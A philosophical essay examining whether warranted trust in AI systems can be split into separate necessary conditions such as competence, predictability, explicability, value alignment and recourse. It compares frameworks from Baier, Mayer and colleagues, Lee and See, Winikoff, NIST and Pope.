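# Whether warranted trust in AI can be divided into separate necessary conditions

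## Warranted trust and what makes a condition necessary

To trust an artificial intelligence (AI) system is to depend on it for something important when it might fail. A patient who acts on a program's diagnosis trusts the program in this sense, as does a loan officer who lends based on an automated credit score. Such trust can be well or badly placed, and regulators and researchers usually distinguish the two by listing what makes a system trustworthy: it is competent and predictable, its reasoning makes sense to people, it has the right goals, and anyone it harms has some means of redress.

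Many of these lists present their items as necessary, so that trust in a system lacking even one of them would be a mistake. This is a strong claim, and it leaves open whether the items are really distinct, whether doing very well on one can make up for doing badly on another, and whether evidence about one is evidence about the rest. The last question is hardest to answer for systems that can recognise when they are being tested. Answering any of these questions requires first defining what trust is, what makes it warranted, and what "necessary" means.

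### Trust and reliance

People rarely trust anyone with everything. They trust a friend with a secret and a mechanic with a car. Philosophers therefore usually treat trust as a three-place relation, in which A trusts B to do X. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier put it slightly differently, as A trusting B with some valued thing C. She imagines a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and paints it. He may mean to be kind, but he is untrustworthy as a babysitter because the parents only left him in charge of the child. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*, Karen Jones argues that the three-place form misses a basic kind of trust that terror often undermines. The three-place form still fits AI well enough, since people mostly give AI systems particular jobs.

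Reliance requires less than trust. In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) borrow a definition from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg: to rely on something to behave in a certain way is to act on the supposition that it will. The motives behind the behaviour do not matter. Baier gives the example of Immanuel Kant, whose walks were so regular that his neighbours could set their clocks by them. If Kant had slept in one day, his neighbours might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Reliance also does not require a good opinion of those relied on. Baier observes that after a poisoning scare, shoppers may still rely on strangers not to tamper with the food because the strangers fear the security guards.

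For Baier, goodwill distinguishes trust from mere reliance. Her first approximation defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Most later philosophers agree that trust is reliance plus some extra factor, but disagree about the factor. Carolyn McLeod's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Trust*, describes objections to the goodwill account. People seem to trust strangers without presuming that they mean well, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Rival accounts replace goodwill with self-interest or moral obligation. Vulnerability is less controversial, because A would not need to trust B if B could not possibly fail A.

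### The contract, and what warrants trust

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that all trust in AI is trust in a contract, an explicit or implicit statement of what the system is to do. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it can maintain that contract. Their example is a model that sorts cases into two classes and gets half of them right, no better than chance. Someone can still sensibly trust this model under a narrower contract, even though it seems untrustworthy overall. Suppose it scores credit applicants, and an explanation shows that it does well on one group and badly on another. A loan officer who knows this can trust its verdicts on the first group, although its overall accuracy is unchanged.

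A person can be capable of keeping a promise and still break it, which is why McLeod counts willingness alongside competence among the clear conditions of trustworthiness. For an AI system, the counterpart of willingness is that it does, in use, what it is able to do. It seems best to read "capable of maintaining the contract" as covering both the system's ability to maintain the contract and its doing so in use.

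"Warranted" is ambiguous too. McLeod separates trust that is justified, meaning rational on the evidence, from trust that is well-grounded, meaning that the person trusted is trustworthy. She also uses the word for trust that is plausible at all, which it is not between people who feel only antagonism. A case in Durán and Pozzi's survey *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (2025) illustrates the difference between the first two senses. Zholia Alemi practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients presumably had the ordinary reasons for trusting a doctor, so their trust was arguably justified, but it was not well-grounded.

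Jacovi and colleagues add a causal requirement. They define trust as warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, one changes the system's ability to keep the contract and sees whether the trust changes too. Suppose a user trusts a prediction tool because its interface looks polished. The tool may well be good, since a large budget tends to pay for both a good model and a good interface. In that case the user is right to expect good predictions, but only by luck. The trust is still unwarranted, because it would stay just as strong if the predictions got worse. This is a practical danger. Jacovi and colleagues cite work by Ghassemi and co-authors in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly improving their accuracy.

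Researchers can apply this definition in an experiment by measuring users' trust, then worsening the system, improving it or replacing it with an oracle, and measuring trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

As stated, though, the test is rather easy to pass, because it requires only that some possible change in trustworthiness would alter the trust. Nearly anyone would stop trusting a tool that began to produce gibberish, even if they had trusted it only for its attractive interface. A useful test would specify a size of change that matters for the contract. For example, it could require that users' trust in a diagnostic program would fall, before patients came to harm, if the program went from missing one tumour in fifty to missing one in ten.

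The test can also be met when trustworthiness affects trust through other people. A layperson who doesn't understand a system may rely on an expert who has examined it, which Jacovi and colleagues call trust by proxy. If the system got worse, the expert would notice, and the layperson would then trust it less.

### The objection that only people can be trustworthy

All this supposes that a machine is the sort of thing one can trust. In 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher and one of the group's 52 members, called the guiding idea "conceptual nonsense" in an op-ed excerpted as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. Only humans, he wrote, can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Part of his complaint was political: good, robust AI in the hands of an untrustworthy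 company would just make its unethical behaviour more effective. Zanotti and colleagues reconstruct the conceptual part as a short argument:

1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill, or keeps moral obligations towards the person who trusts it.
2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
3. Therefore AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

On this view, calling AI systems untrustworthy is also a category mistake, like calling a number green.

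Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) develops the argument in more detail. He breaks trust between people into confidence, competence, vulnerability, the possibility of betrayal, and the trusted party's motive. AI can meet the first three, he argues, but it cannot feel anything for the person who depends on it or bear responsibility for failing them. We can therefore only predict what it will do, which supports reliance but not trust. He uses Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff decently because he fears legal sanctions. Staff who know this can rely on him without trusting him. Ryan also thinks that calling a machine trustworthy draws responsibility away from the people who build and deploy it. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (2022) raises the same worry. He restricts his claim to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks,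 because general AI was then still speculative. Today's general-purpose models fit that description badly, so the second premise needs a new defence for them, though it may well get one.

Some defenders of trust in AI reject that premise, and Durán and Pozzi list accounts on which AI systems have a minimal sort of agency or intention. Others reject the first premise. Andrea Ferrario and co-authors hold that trusting a system means relying on it without monitoring it, which requires no motive. Nickel holds that people show trust through the discretion they give the system, while the designers carry the obligations. Sutrop more or less agrees with the sceptics that what looks like trust in AI is really trust in its designers and developers.

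Zanotti and colleagues prefer to treat trust in people and trust in AI as two notions with a shared core. In both, the trusting party is vulnerable and the trusted party must be reliable, but reliability is not enough. Trust in AI also requires things like fairness, transparency and respect for the user's autonomy. One of their main examples is software that detects skin cancer very well in testing but does worse on dark skin. That software is unreliable for patients with dark skin, however, so a reliability condition tied to a contract that specifies who the patients are already covers the fault. Their question of who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis better shows that reliability is not enough, because greater accuracy would not settle it.

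Philosophers were still having this argument at the end of 2025, which Ferrario (2025) found "somewhat disheartening." Pritchard's *Generative AI is untrustworthy* (2026) has since taken up the question for the newest systems.

The question of conditions can be examined before that debate is settled. Ryan would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI", but anyone who takes his advice still has to say when relying on a given system for a given job is warranted, and will soon want a list of conditions. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) frames its whole subject as warranted reliance and still proposes three "necessary, non-fungible conditions". The causal test also works just as well with "reliance" in place of "trust". The sceptics' arguments do limit how some conditions can be worded. A condition about values has to concern what a system's choices aim at, and cannot require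 the system to care about anyone. A condition about accountability has to name a person or institution that answers for harm. Within those limits, "trust" can keep a thin sense, meaning reliance that leaves one vulnerable, and the remaining disagreement with Ryan is about which word to use.

### Three senses of "necessary"

Suppose someone claims that trust in an AI system requires some condition C. The claim could mean any of these:

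- C is constitutively necessary: without it, the system is not trustworthy.
- C is evidentially necessary: without it, nobody could have good enough grounds to believe that the system is trustworthy.
- C is psychologically necessary: without it, people do not in fact trust the system.

If the developers of the skin-cancer software never tested it on dark skin, that would not make it untrustworthy, because it might still work well there. Nor would it stop clinicians from trusting the software. But a hospital would have no good grounds for believing that the software works on dark-skinned patients until somebody checked. Representative testing is therefore necessary here only in the evidential sense. Unlike constitutive necessity, evidential necessity depends on the methods available, so the testing could stop being necessary if researchers found another dependable way to predict how the software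 would perform.

Psychological necessity is largely unrelated to either. Ryan quotes Onora O'Neill's remark that being trustworthy is neither necessary nor sufficient for gaining trust, since deceivers win it and trustworthy people often fail to. There is also little reason to expect one psychological requirement to hold for everybody, because *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) concludes that what people trust varies across systems, individuals and contexts.

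It is easy to confuse these senses in an argument. If users refuse to act on unexplained decisions, that supports only a psychological claim. If an auditor cannot verify a system without seeing inside it, the problem is evidential, and the system may still be trustworthy.

*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* includes "epistemic access" among its three conditions, which seems to concern what users can inspect and contest. The condition looks evidential, because taking access away does not make the system itself better or worse. The paper nonetheless treats it as constitutive. This apparent slide is defensible because the paper's subject is a relation between user and system, and access may be part of what makes the user's reliance warranted without being part of what makes the system trustworthy.

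### How a necessity claim fails

A single case of warranted trust without condition C refutes the claim that warranted trust requires C, even if C is usually present. The kind of case needed depends on the sense of "necessary". A critic can refute a constitutive claim with a system that keeps its contract without C, even if nobody knows that it does. Refuting an evidential claim requires showing that someone could have good grounds for trust without C. A psychological claim is refuted by a person who trusts without C, even if that trust is foolish.

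In debates about trust between people, philosophers who defend a necessary condition seldom give it up at the first counterexample. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car while half expecting trouble, in the hope that this will make the child more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust, and it challenges any account on which trust requires confidence that the other party will perform. Pope (2024), in *The Conditions of Trust*, describes how defenders of such an account can reply. A strict defender denies that the parents trust the child and says that they merely hope. A more tolerant one accepts the case as a derivative, non-standard form of trust and keeps the condition for the standard form.

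A defender can also weaken the condition. Karen Jones at first interpreted goodwill broadly enough that it could include conscientiousness as well as friendly feeling. She later gave up goodwill accounts of trust altogether, partly because she worried that the broad interpretation made the term "a meaningless catchall".

These replies have problems. If a defender refuses to call any case without C "trust", then "trust requires C" becomes true by definition and doesn't help a hospital choose software. The reply also doesn't work for warranted reliance, because a person who has good reason to rely on the system without C is still a counterexample, whatever we call the attitude. And if the defender broadens C to fit every counterexample, C no longer rules anything out. Pope concludes that the search for a single set of necessary and sufficient conditions fails, and that trust comes in many forms.

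Separate necessary conditions may be somewhat easier to find for trust in AI, because a contract narrows the question to trust in a system for a particular task. A condition that fails for trust in general might hold for unsupervised decisions about medical treatment. Restricting the claim in this way is reasonable if there is an independent reason for the restriction. If the only reason is to avoid a counterexample, the restriction just delays the claim's failure.

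### Two senses of "separable"

The conditions on a list could all be necessary without being separate. Ferrario, in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), calls the trustworthiness of an AI system a "composite property", made up of the capabilities that the system must maintain to function correctly in its context. But the parts of a composite may depend on one another. Conditions are separable in existence if each can hold without the others, and separable in testing if someone can find out whether each holds without finding out whether the others do.

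A list that fails in the first way contains a redundant entry. If one entry were "diagnoses skin lesions correctly" and another "diagnoses melanoma correctly", the second would add nothing, since any system that met the first would also meet the second. The reverse is not true, because a system could be excellent at diagnosing melanoma and poor at diagnosing all other skin lesions.

Conditions for trust can often be tested separately. Jacovi and colleagues argue that broad trust rests on many contracts, each with its own method of evaluation. An evaluator can check for racial discrimination, for instance, by comparing a model's performance on large groups of people of different races, which is a separate test from measuring its overall accuracy. Durán and Pozzi make a similar point about computational reliabilism, the view that good methods and scientific scrutiny can justify belief in a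 model's outputs without anyone examining its inner workings. The indicators of reliability come from independent sources, so technical validation, for example, does not depend on scientific debate about the results.

Conditions can be distinct but still hard to test separately. If a financial adviser recommends a bad fund, the reason could be incompetence or a hidden commission, and the client cannot tell which from the recommendation alone. Testing conditions separately can also make it seem that they can all be met at once when they cannot. For example, an auditor can check a model against each of several formal measures of fairness, but as Jacovi and colleagues point out, no model can satisfy them all.

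## How the main frameworks divide trust into parts

Researchers have proposed dozens of lists of what trust depends on. Some describe what leads people to trust, others describe what would make their trust well placed, and their authors don't always say which they mean. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviews papers from two AI ethics conferences and notes that researchers use "trustworthiness" both for an objective attribute of a system and for a user's perception of it. The review kept only 43 of the 235 papers screened, excluding, among others, those that discussed the need for trustworthiness without defining, measuring or modelling it.

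If a list describes what leads people to trust, calling one of its items necessary is at most a psychological claim.

### Lists of what leads people to trust

One of the most influential lists comes from management research. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) wanted to explain why people in organisations trust some colleagues more than others. They went through more than twenty earlier accounts, some with a single factor and one with ten, and settled on three characteristics that people look for in the person they might trust:

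- Ability is the set of skills that gives someone influence in a specific domain.
- Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts them, aside from any profit motive.
- Integrity is keeping to principles that the person who trusts them finds acceptable.

On this definition, a manager who consistently puts profit above everything else lacks integrity in the eyes of anyone who rejects that principle.

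Mayer and colleagues say that a perceived lack of any of the three factors can undermine trust. For example, a well-meaning mentor who doesn't understand the organisation may tell the wrong people about a junior colleague's mistakes and damage her career. But they don't call any of the factors necessary. They treat trustworthiness as a continuum, and they allow that a manager of doubtful integrity might still win the trust of one employee whom he repeatedly favours. They don't say how low each factor can go before trust disappears.

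They also describe the three factors as "separable", meaning that each can vary independently even though the three are related. Later measurements support this only weakly. Pope describes a study by Joseph Hamm and Lesa Hoffman of rural landowners in Nebraska and their trust in the officials who manage natural resources. Six dimensions of trust, including perceived competence, care and shared values, correlated at about 0.9, so they shared over 80% of their variance. Still, a model that merged five of the six into one fit the data significantly worse. The landowners apparently did distinguish competence from care, but those who rated the officials highly on one nearly always rated them highly on the other. The study measured perceptions, and the officials' actual competence and care may be much less closely linked.

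In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) applied similar categories to machines. To explain why people rely on automation too much or too little, they sorted the factors from fourteen earlier studies under three headings. Performance is what the automation does and has done, including its reliability, predictability and ability. Process is how it works, particularly whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as the designers intended. Lee and See match these headings to ability, integrity and benevolence, respectively.

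The last two match only loosely. A person's integrity depends on which principles they keep, but an algorithm can suit its task perfectly and still serve a principle that the user would reject. Designers' intentions may also differ from what is good for the user.

Lee and See do not claim that any of the three bases is necessary either. They say that trust can be fragile when it rests on only one basis and robust when it rests on several. They also care whether trust is appropriate, meaning that it matches what the automation can do, and they present the three bases as kinds of information that help people achieve this match. Their list is therefore closer to an account of warranted trust than Mayer and colleagues' is.

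Mayer later helped extend his model to AI. In *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations*, Singh and Mayer treat the software and the organisation that runs it together as the trusted party, because attributing benevolence to the software alone hides what people contribute. One of their examples separates benevolence from integrity. If a bank's mortgage system favours married applicants, a married couple who oppose such discrimination could see the system as benevolent towards them but lacking in integrity. Anyone proposing a single condition for "values" would have to specify which of the two they mean.

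### Lists of what makes trust warranted

Winikoff, in *Towards Trusting Autonomous Systems* (2018), claims most explicitly that trust has necessary conditions. He asks when people will appropriately trust autonomous systems, meaning systems that make decisions and act on them without human approval. He proposes three prerequisites: recourse for people whom the system harms, the system's ability to explain its decisions, and verification and validation to provide assurance that the system has certain key properties in all situations. He says all three are necessary, though perhaps not sufficient.

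Winikoff's reasons support different senses of "necessary". He argues that autonomous systems can behave in ways too complex for ordinary testing to cover, so developers need formal methods, which use mathematics to show that software meets a specification. He accepts that people may stake their lives on a system that nobody has adequately verified, but he calls such trust excessive. This is an argument for evidential necessity. For explanation, he relies partly on a study in which physicians rated the ability to explain advice as the most important attribute of decision-support software and did not insist on perfect accuracy. The study shows what physicians were willing to accept, which is closer to psychological necessity. He argues for recourse because no system is perfect, so people need a safety net.

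Winikoff adds a fourth element, value-based reasoning, which he considers desirable but not essential. A system with this ability represents human values explicitly and reasons about them. For example, a care system might weigh an elderly person's wish to go for a walk against the risk that she will get lost. Value-based reasoning is only one method of achieving value alignment, so treating it as optional doesn't make alignment optional. A system can act in line with people's values without representing them, as lift doors do when they reopen because someone is in the way. The properties that Winikoff wants developers to verify could also include not harming people.

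He also limits his claims to systems that do not keep learning, and sets aside human-level AI. Applying his three prerequisites to today's general-purpose models would therefore require further argument.

In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), who work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, discuss more recent systems, assistants that plan and carry out tasks for a user. They propose just two conditions, competence and alignment, but apply them to both the assistant and its developer. The assistant must be able to do what it is supposed to do and must be aligned with the user's values and interests. The developer must be competent enough to build such an assistant and must have the motives and commitments to align it with users. In one of their examples, a user thinks of an assistant as a trusted friend who books holidays to suit her, but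 its developer has designed it to favour hotels and airlines that pay for access. The fault is in the developer's aims, since the assistant may be very capable and do just what its developer wants.

The conditions on the developer seem to differ in status from those on the assistant. If a careless developer happened to produce a competent and aligned assistant, a user could rely on it today without being let down. But developers update their products, so someone who plans to use the assistant for years also depends on what the developer does next. Meeting the developer conditions is therefore plausibly part of what makes long-term trust warranted, while for short-term trust it looks more like evidence about the assistant.

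The line between competence and alignment is not very sharp in this framework either. Manzini and colleagues describe a medical assistant whose developers fine-tuned it on a Reddit forum where non-experts discuss their health. As a result, its advice is persuasive but unsafe. They treat this as accidental misalignment with the developers' goals, but one could equally say that the assistant is bad at medicine.

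Government bodies usually publish longer lists. In its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST calls only validity and reliability a necessary condition, and expects organisations to balance the characteristics according to how they use the system. Manzini and colleagues describe much the same list as typical of frameworks for trustworthy AI.

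*What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence* (Purves, Sturm and Madock 2024) points out that such lists come without an explanation of why fairness or transparency, for example, would make a system worthy of trust rather than just being good for it to have. Pope discusses one possible explanation, Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp's proposal that a system's obligations come from its function, meaning what its designers built it to do and what explains why people keep using systems of that type. He objects that it is unclear why a system's function would oblige it to be fair. The usual reasons for wanting fairness are ethical, and they apply whatever the system is for.

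Purves and colleagues base their own account on trust in institutions. They understand an AI system as distributed and embedded in an institution, and argue that a trustworthy one is competent at its assigned task, responds to the morally important facts about the decisions it informs, and provides public evidence of both. They hope to avoid both the view that only full moral agents can be trustworthy and the view that trustworthiness is no more than reliability.

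### Where the lists overlap and where they have gaps

The table below compares these frameworks using five conditions. Competence is the ability to do what the contract requires in the circumstances it covers. Predictability is how well an observer can foresee what a system will do, what will result, or what limits it will keep to. Reasoning is explicable if someone can explain it to people accurately and understandably. Value alignment is agreement between what a system's choices aim at and what the people relying on it want or are owed. Recourse is the means to contest or reverse a harmful decision, or to get compensation for it.

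| Framework | Competence | Predictability | Explicable reasoning | Value alignment | Recourse | Does it claim necessity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayer and colleagues | Ability | Partly, within integrity | None | Benevolence and integrity | None | No |
| Lee and See | Performance | Performance | Process, in part | Purpose, in part | None | No |
| Winikoff | Only through verification | Only through verification | Explanation | Value-based reasoning, optional | Recourse | Yes, for recourse, explanation and verification |
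| Manzini and colleagues | Competence | None | None | Alignment | None | Implied, for assistant and developer |
| Purves and colleagues | Competence | None | Public evidence, in part | Responsiveness to moral facts | None | Implied, for one class of decisions |
| NIST | Valid and reliable | Reliable, in part | Explainable and interpretable | Fair and privacy-enhanced, in part | Accountable, in part | Only for validity and reliability |

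Some of these placements are debatable. For instance, NIST's "secure and resilient" has no column of its own, but it fits under competence if the contract covers working under attack.

Every framework includes competence in some form, although Winikoff only asks for assurance of it. The frameworks differ most on where predictability belongs. Mayer and colleagues treat consistency as part of what makes someone seem to have integrity, but note that a person can also be consistently self-serving. Lee and See put reliability under performance and consistency under process. Perhaps predictability is hard to place because the word covers several things. For example, a system might be predictable in that it always stays within certain limits, even though nobody can say exactly what it will do next.

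Recourse is missing from most of the lists, in some cases for a principled reason. In a definition that Pope quotes, Mayer and colleagues describe trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". Under this definition, a right to compensation looks like protection for people who cannot fully trust. Manzini and colleagues similarly hold that the more evidence people have for their expectations, the less they need to trust. They treat the unpredictability of AI systems as a reason why the concept of trust applies to those systems. Someone who wants to know when it is sensible to depend on a system will be less inclined to leave out safeguards and evidence, because both affect the answer.

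Other lists come close to the same five conditions. Mehrotra and colleagues cite Bertram Malle's list, in which a trustworthy system is competent, reliable, transparent and benevolent, and has ethical integrity. This list covers the first four conditions, splitting value alignment into benevolence and ethical integrity, but leaves out recourse.

### Properties, evidence and arrangements

The table puts different kinds of things in the same column. Under competence, for instance, Mayer and colleagues list ability itself, while Winikoff lists a way of checking for it. Some items are properties of the system, such as competence and alignment. Others are ways of learning about it, such as explanation, verification and public evidence. Recourse and accountability are arrangements that people and institutions have to provide.

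A framework seems clearer when it separates what has to be true for trust to be warranted from how anyone could find out. Once these are separated, some of the frameworks differ less than they appear to. Winikoff does not list competence and Manzini and colleagues do not list verification, but the verification Winikoff requires of developers will normally include checking that the system can do its job. Manzini and colleagues deal with evidence separately. They want it from the assistant's design, the developer's organisational practices and third-party governance, and they warn that it can only be a signal of trustworthiness.

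The distinction also helps to show in what sense each condition might be necessary. Properties of the system are plausibly constitutive necessities, and means of knowing about it are plausibly evidential ones, since losing those means leaves the system itself unchanged. Purves and colleagues nevertheless make public evidence a feature of a trustworthy system. This is easier to defend on their institutional model, because an institution that conceals how it makes decisions about people may well be less worthy of those people's trust. Recourse doesn't fit neatly into either category. A right of appeal does not make the original decision better or show that it was correct, although it may reduce what a person stands to lose by relying on it.

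Two of the five conditions each combine two factors. A system's predictability depends on how regular its behaviour is and how much the observer knows about it. Explicable reasoning requires that an accurate and understandable account is possible and that somebody is able to supply it. A system might reason in a way that experts could explain to users, while its developer gives users no explanation. Whether that system fails the condition depends on which of the two requirements was intended.

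Mixing properties with evidence can also lead to double counting. Singh and Mayer cross ability, benevolence and integrity with fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in a grid, write questions for each cell, and suggest adding up the answers. A bank with fair and well-documented lending decisions would gain points for both fairness and transparency, even though much of the documentation's value is that it lets people confirm the fairness.

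### Pope's objection

All of these frameworks assume that trust, or warranted trust, has a small number of parts that can be listed. Pope's argument against defining trust by necessary and sufficient conditions seems to count against that assumption. He argues that each of the main theories of trust faces counterexamples, often drawn from rival theories. He describes a brilliant physician who cares only about the intellectual challenge of her cases and works under close professional oversight. Her patients can trust her, which counts against the view that trust requires goodwill. Philip Nickel holds that trusting someone to do something means taking them to be obliged to do it, but infants trust their mothers, and it is implausible that they have any idea of obligation. Pope takes the ease of producing such cases as inductive evidence that no single definition will work.

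Pope also thinks that these theories struggle to explain how trust supports cooperation. Suppose Paula is in an unfamiliar city and is ready to follow a stranger's directions, although she has no idea whether he is reliable or means well. If a theorist denies that Paula trusts the stranger, then trust does not explain their cooperation, or presumably much other everyday cooperation. If the theorist accepts that she trusts him, the theorist has to claim that people in her position always credit strangers with goodwill, reliability or whatever else the theory requires, which Pope finds implausible.

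Pope argues that people disagree about the conditions for trust even within a single context, so the disagreement can't be fully resolved by letting the conditions vary with context, for example by requiring goodwill between friends but not in business. In his example, a patient learns that her dentist, who works tirelessly at his practice, disdains his patients. She feels that he has broken her trust. He can reasonably answer that he is trustworthy when it comes to dentistry, and knowing that the context is dentistry doesn't settle which of them is right.

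Pope's alternative, pragmatic pluralism, holds that the many forms of trust share the function of disposing people to rely on others. The forms differ in the conditions under which a person is ready to rely on someone else. For example, two patients may want the same physician's opinion on their test results, but one will rely on it only if the physician cares about her, while the other considers only professional competence. Pope counts these as two forms of trust. He doubts that anyone could complete the list of possible conditions, but he cites evidence that a fairly small set of factors explains most of the variation in people's trust in most cases.

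This theory describes the conditions under which people do trust, and Pope states explicitly that it cannot establish when they should. It counts sexist and abusive forms of trust as trust. He reads frameworks for trustworthy AI as proposals about what should make people willing to rely on a system, and he thinks philosophers and applied scientists should work on such proposals, so he does not oppose the lists in the table.

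Pope's counterexamples could still count against them if similar cases exist for warranted reliance. The physician case is one. Her record and the oversight she works under make it sensible to rely on her, so goodwill is not necessary for warranted reliance on a doctor. The infant case is not, because it shows only that infants trust, not that their trust is warranted. Paula's reliance on a stranger may be reasonable if strangers usually give good directions, but if this stranger doesn't know the city, he is not trustworthy for directions, however she feels about him. None of the three is a case of well-placed reliance on someone who can't do the job, so Pope's examples are much stronger evidence against conditions about motives than against a competence condition.

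### Lists restricted to one kind of task

Purves and colleagues offer a good test of whether pluralism also rules out narrower lists, since they apply their three features only to what they call qualification problems, which are decisions about whether a person qualifies for some beneficial or harmful treatment, such as a loan or a prison sentence. They argue from the nature of trust that only systems used for such decisions can be trustworthy or untrustworthy at all, so the restriction is not just a way to avoid counterexamples. This implies that a navigation app, for example, could be reliable or unreliable but never untrustworthy, which many of its users would find odd.

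When a bank uses software to decide on loans, competence seems a safe condition for warranted trust, because nobody has good reason to rely on credit scores that are no better than guesses for the applicants in question. Responsiveness to the morally important facts is less straightforward. One applicant may want the bank to apply the same rules to everybody, while another thinks it should make allowances for payments she missed when she was ill. Both can agree that the software must respond to the morally important facts and still disagree about what those facts are. This is the same dispute as in the dentist example, but within a single task. The condition still holds, but only because it doesn't specify which facts are morally important.

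Of the three conditions, public evidence is the most open to challenge. The bank's own auditor, who has full access to the software and its record, could have excellent grounds for relying on it even if the bank published nothing. An applicant has no such access and might well need public evidence. So public evidence can be necessary for one person's trust but not for another's, even when the software and the task are the same.

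Pluralism is compatible with restricted lists, but it shows that naming the task may not restrict them enough. A necessity claim about the loan software also has to specify who is relying on the software and what the bank owes them, and the contract can include both. A critic of such a specific claim could no longer object that people elsewhere trust on other grounds, and would have to find someone in the applicant's position, owed the same things, whose reliance is warranted without the condition.

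## How competent a system must be, and at what

Competence has the best claim of any condition to being necessary, since all the frameworks compared above include it and Pope's counterexamples leave it untouched. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. Trust in a system for a task is warranted only if the system is trustworthy for that task.
2. A system is trustworthy for a task only if it does what the contract asks, as often as the contract asks, under the conditions that the contract covers.
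3. Except by luck, a system will not do this unless it has the ability to.
4. Therefore trust in a system for a task is warranted only if the system is competent at what the contract asks.

Premise 1 follows from the causal definition of warranted trust, since a system's trustworthiness cannot cause anyone's trust if the system is not trustworthy. The case of the unqualified psychiatrist shows that the premise fails if "warranted" only means justified by the evidence. The argument therefore supports a claim about what warranted trust consists of.

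Premise 3 doesn't need its exception for luck if the contract covers conditions that could easily arise as well as those that did. For example, a forecasting program for a desert town might output "no rain" every day. If its contract is to warn of floods, the program is useless, even if it has a perfect record over a dry year by luck.

So the argument works, but its conclusion is nearly true by definition, because competence just means being able to do what the contract requires. The harder questions are what the contract should require and how anyone could tell that a system meets it.

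### The teenager and the cautious program

Therapeutic trust looks like a counterexample to this argument. Parents may leave a teenager in charge of the house for a weekend to teach him responsibility, even though they half expect a disaster.

But the parents' doubts are usually about whether the teenager will behave, and they assume that he can lock the doors and not throw a party. They would not leave a four-year-old in charge to teach her responsibility. According to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Karen Jones and others hold that the parents' attitude is that the teenager ought to look after the house, rather than optimism that he will. That attitude can be entirely appropriate even if he wrecks the place.

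The case does show that it can be sensible to hand over a task without good grounds for expecting success. The parents may value the lesson more than the furniture, and they can limit their losses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of buying extra insurance before lending a teenager the car, which seems compatible with trusting him. Teaching responsibility is mostly not a reason to hand a task to AI, since being relied on does not by itself make a program more responsible. Developers can retrain a program on its mistakes, but that justifies a trial in which somebody checks the results, not depending on them.

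A weak system that abstains when unsure can be safer to rely on than a stronger one that always answers. Suppose a program examines 1,000 images of skin lesions, gives a verdict on only 100, and gets 99 of those right. It refers the other 900 to a dermatologist. A second program gives a verdict on all 1,000 and gets 800 right. The second program diagnoses about eight times as many lesions correctly, but a clinic that acts on verdicts without checking them has better grounds for relying on the first, because one in a hundred of its verdicts is wrong, compared with one in five of the second program's.

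General competence at diagnosing skin lesions is therefore not necessary for warranted trust. The first program is still competent at separating the cases it can diagnose from those it can't, which is what its contract requires. The contract must also set a minimum share of cases to answer, because a program that refused every case would never be wrong. Competence at what the contract requires passes both tests as a necessary condition, and for some programs it may include identifying cases they should not answer.

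### When to accept an answer

How likely a system's answer must be to be right depends on what is at stake. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, consider a user who can do a task herself at a cost of e, and be sure to succeed, or pay an AI agent a smaller fee c to attempt it. The completed task is worth r to her. If the agent's chance of success is p, delegating is worth rp − c on average, while doing the task herself is worth r − e. She should delegate if

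p > 1 − (e − c)/r.

If her own effort costs $30 and the agent charges $10, the agent needs a better than 80% chance of success on a task worth $100, and better than 98% on a task worth $1,000. This model assumes that a failed task is worth nothing but does no damage. If failure also does damage worth h, then r + h replaces r in the formula, so a $100 task that could cause $900 of damage also requires better than 98%.

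To apply this rule, the user needs to know how likely the system is to succeed at her particular task, and an average over all tasks may be a poor guide. The philosophers Dorsch and Deroy make this kind of information central to their account of reliability. They define reliability as consistent competence, which means that a system succeeds at its task and would also succeed in relevant situations that have not arisen. They argue that a system can stay consistently competent only if it monitors its own decisions, evaluates them against an internal model, and corrects itself accordingly. This process is called procedural metacognition in people and other animals, and Dorsch and Deroy want machines to imitate it.

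This seems too strong as a claim about all systems. A pocket calculator is consistently competent at arithmetic without monitoring anything. The claim is more plausible for systems that do much better on some cases than on others.

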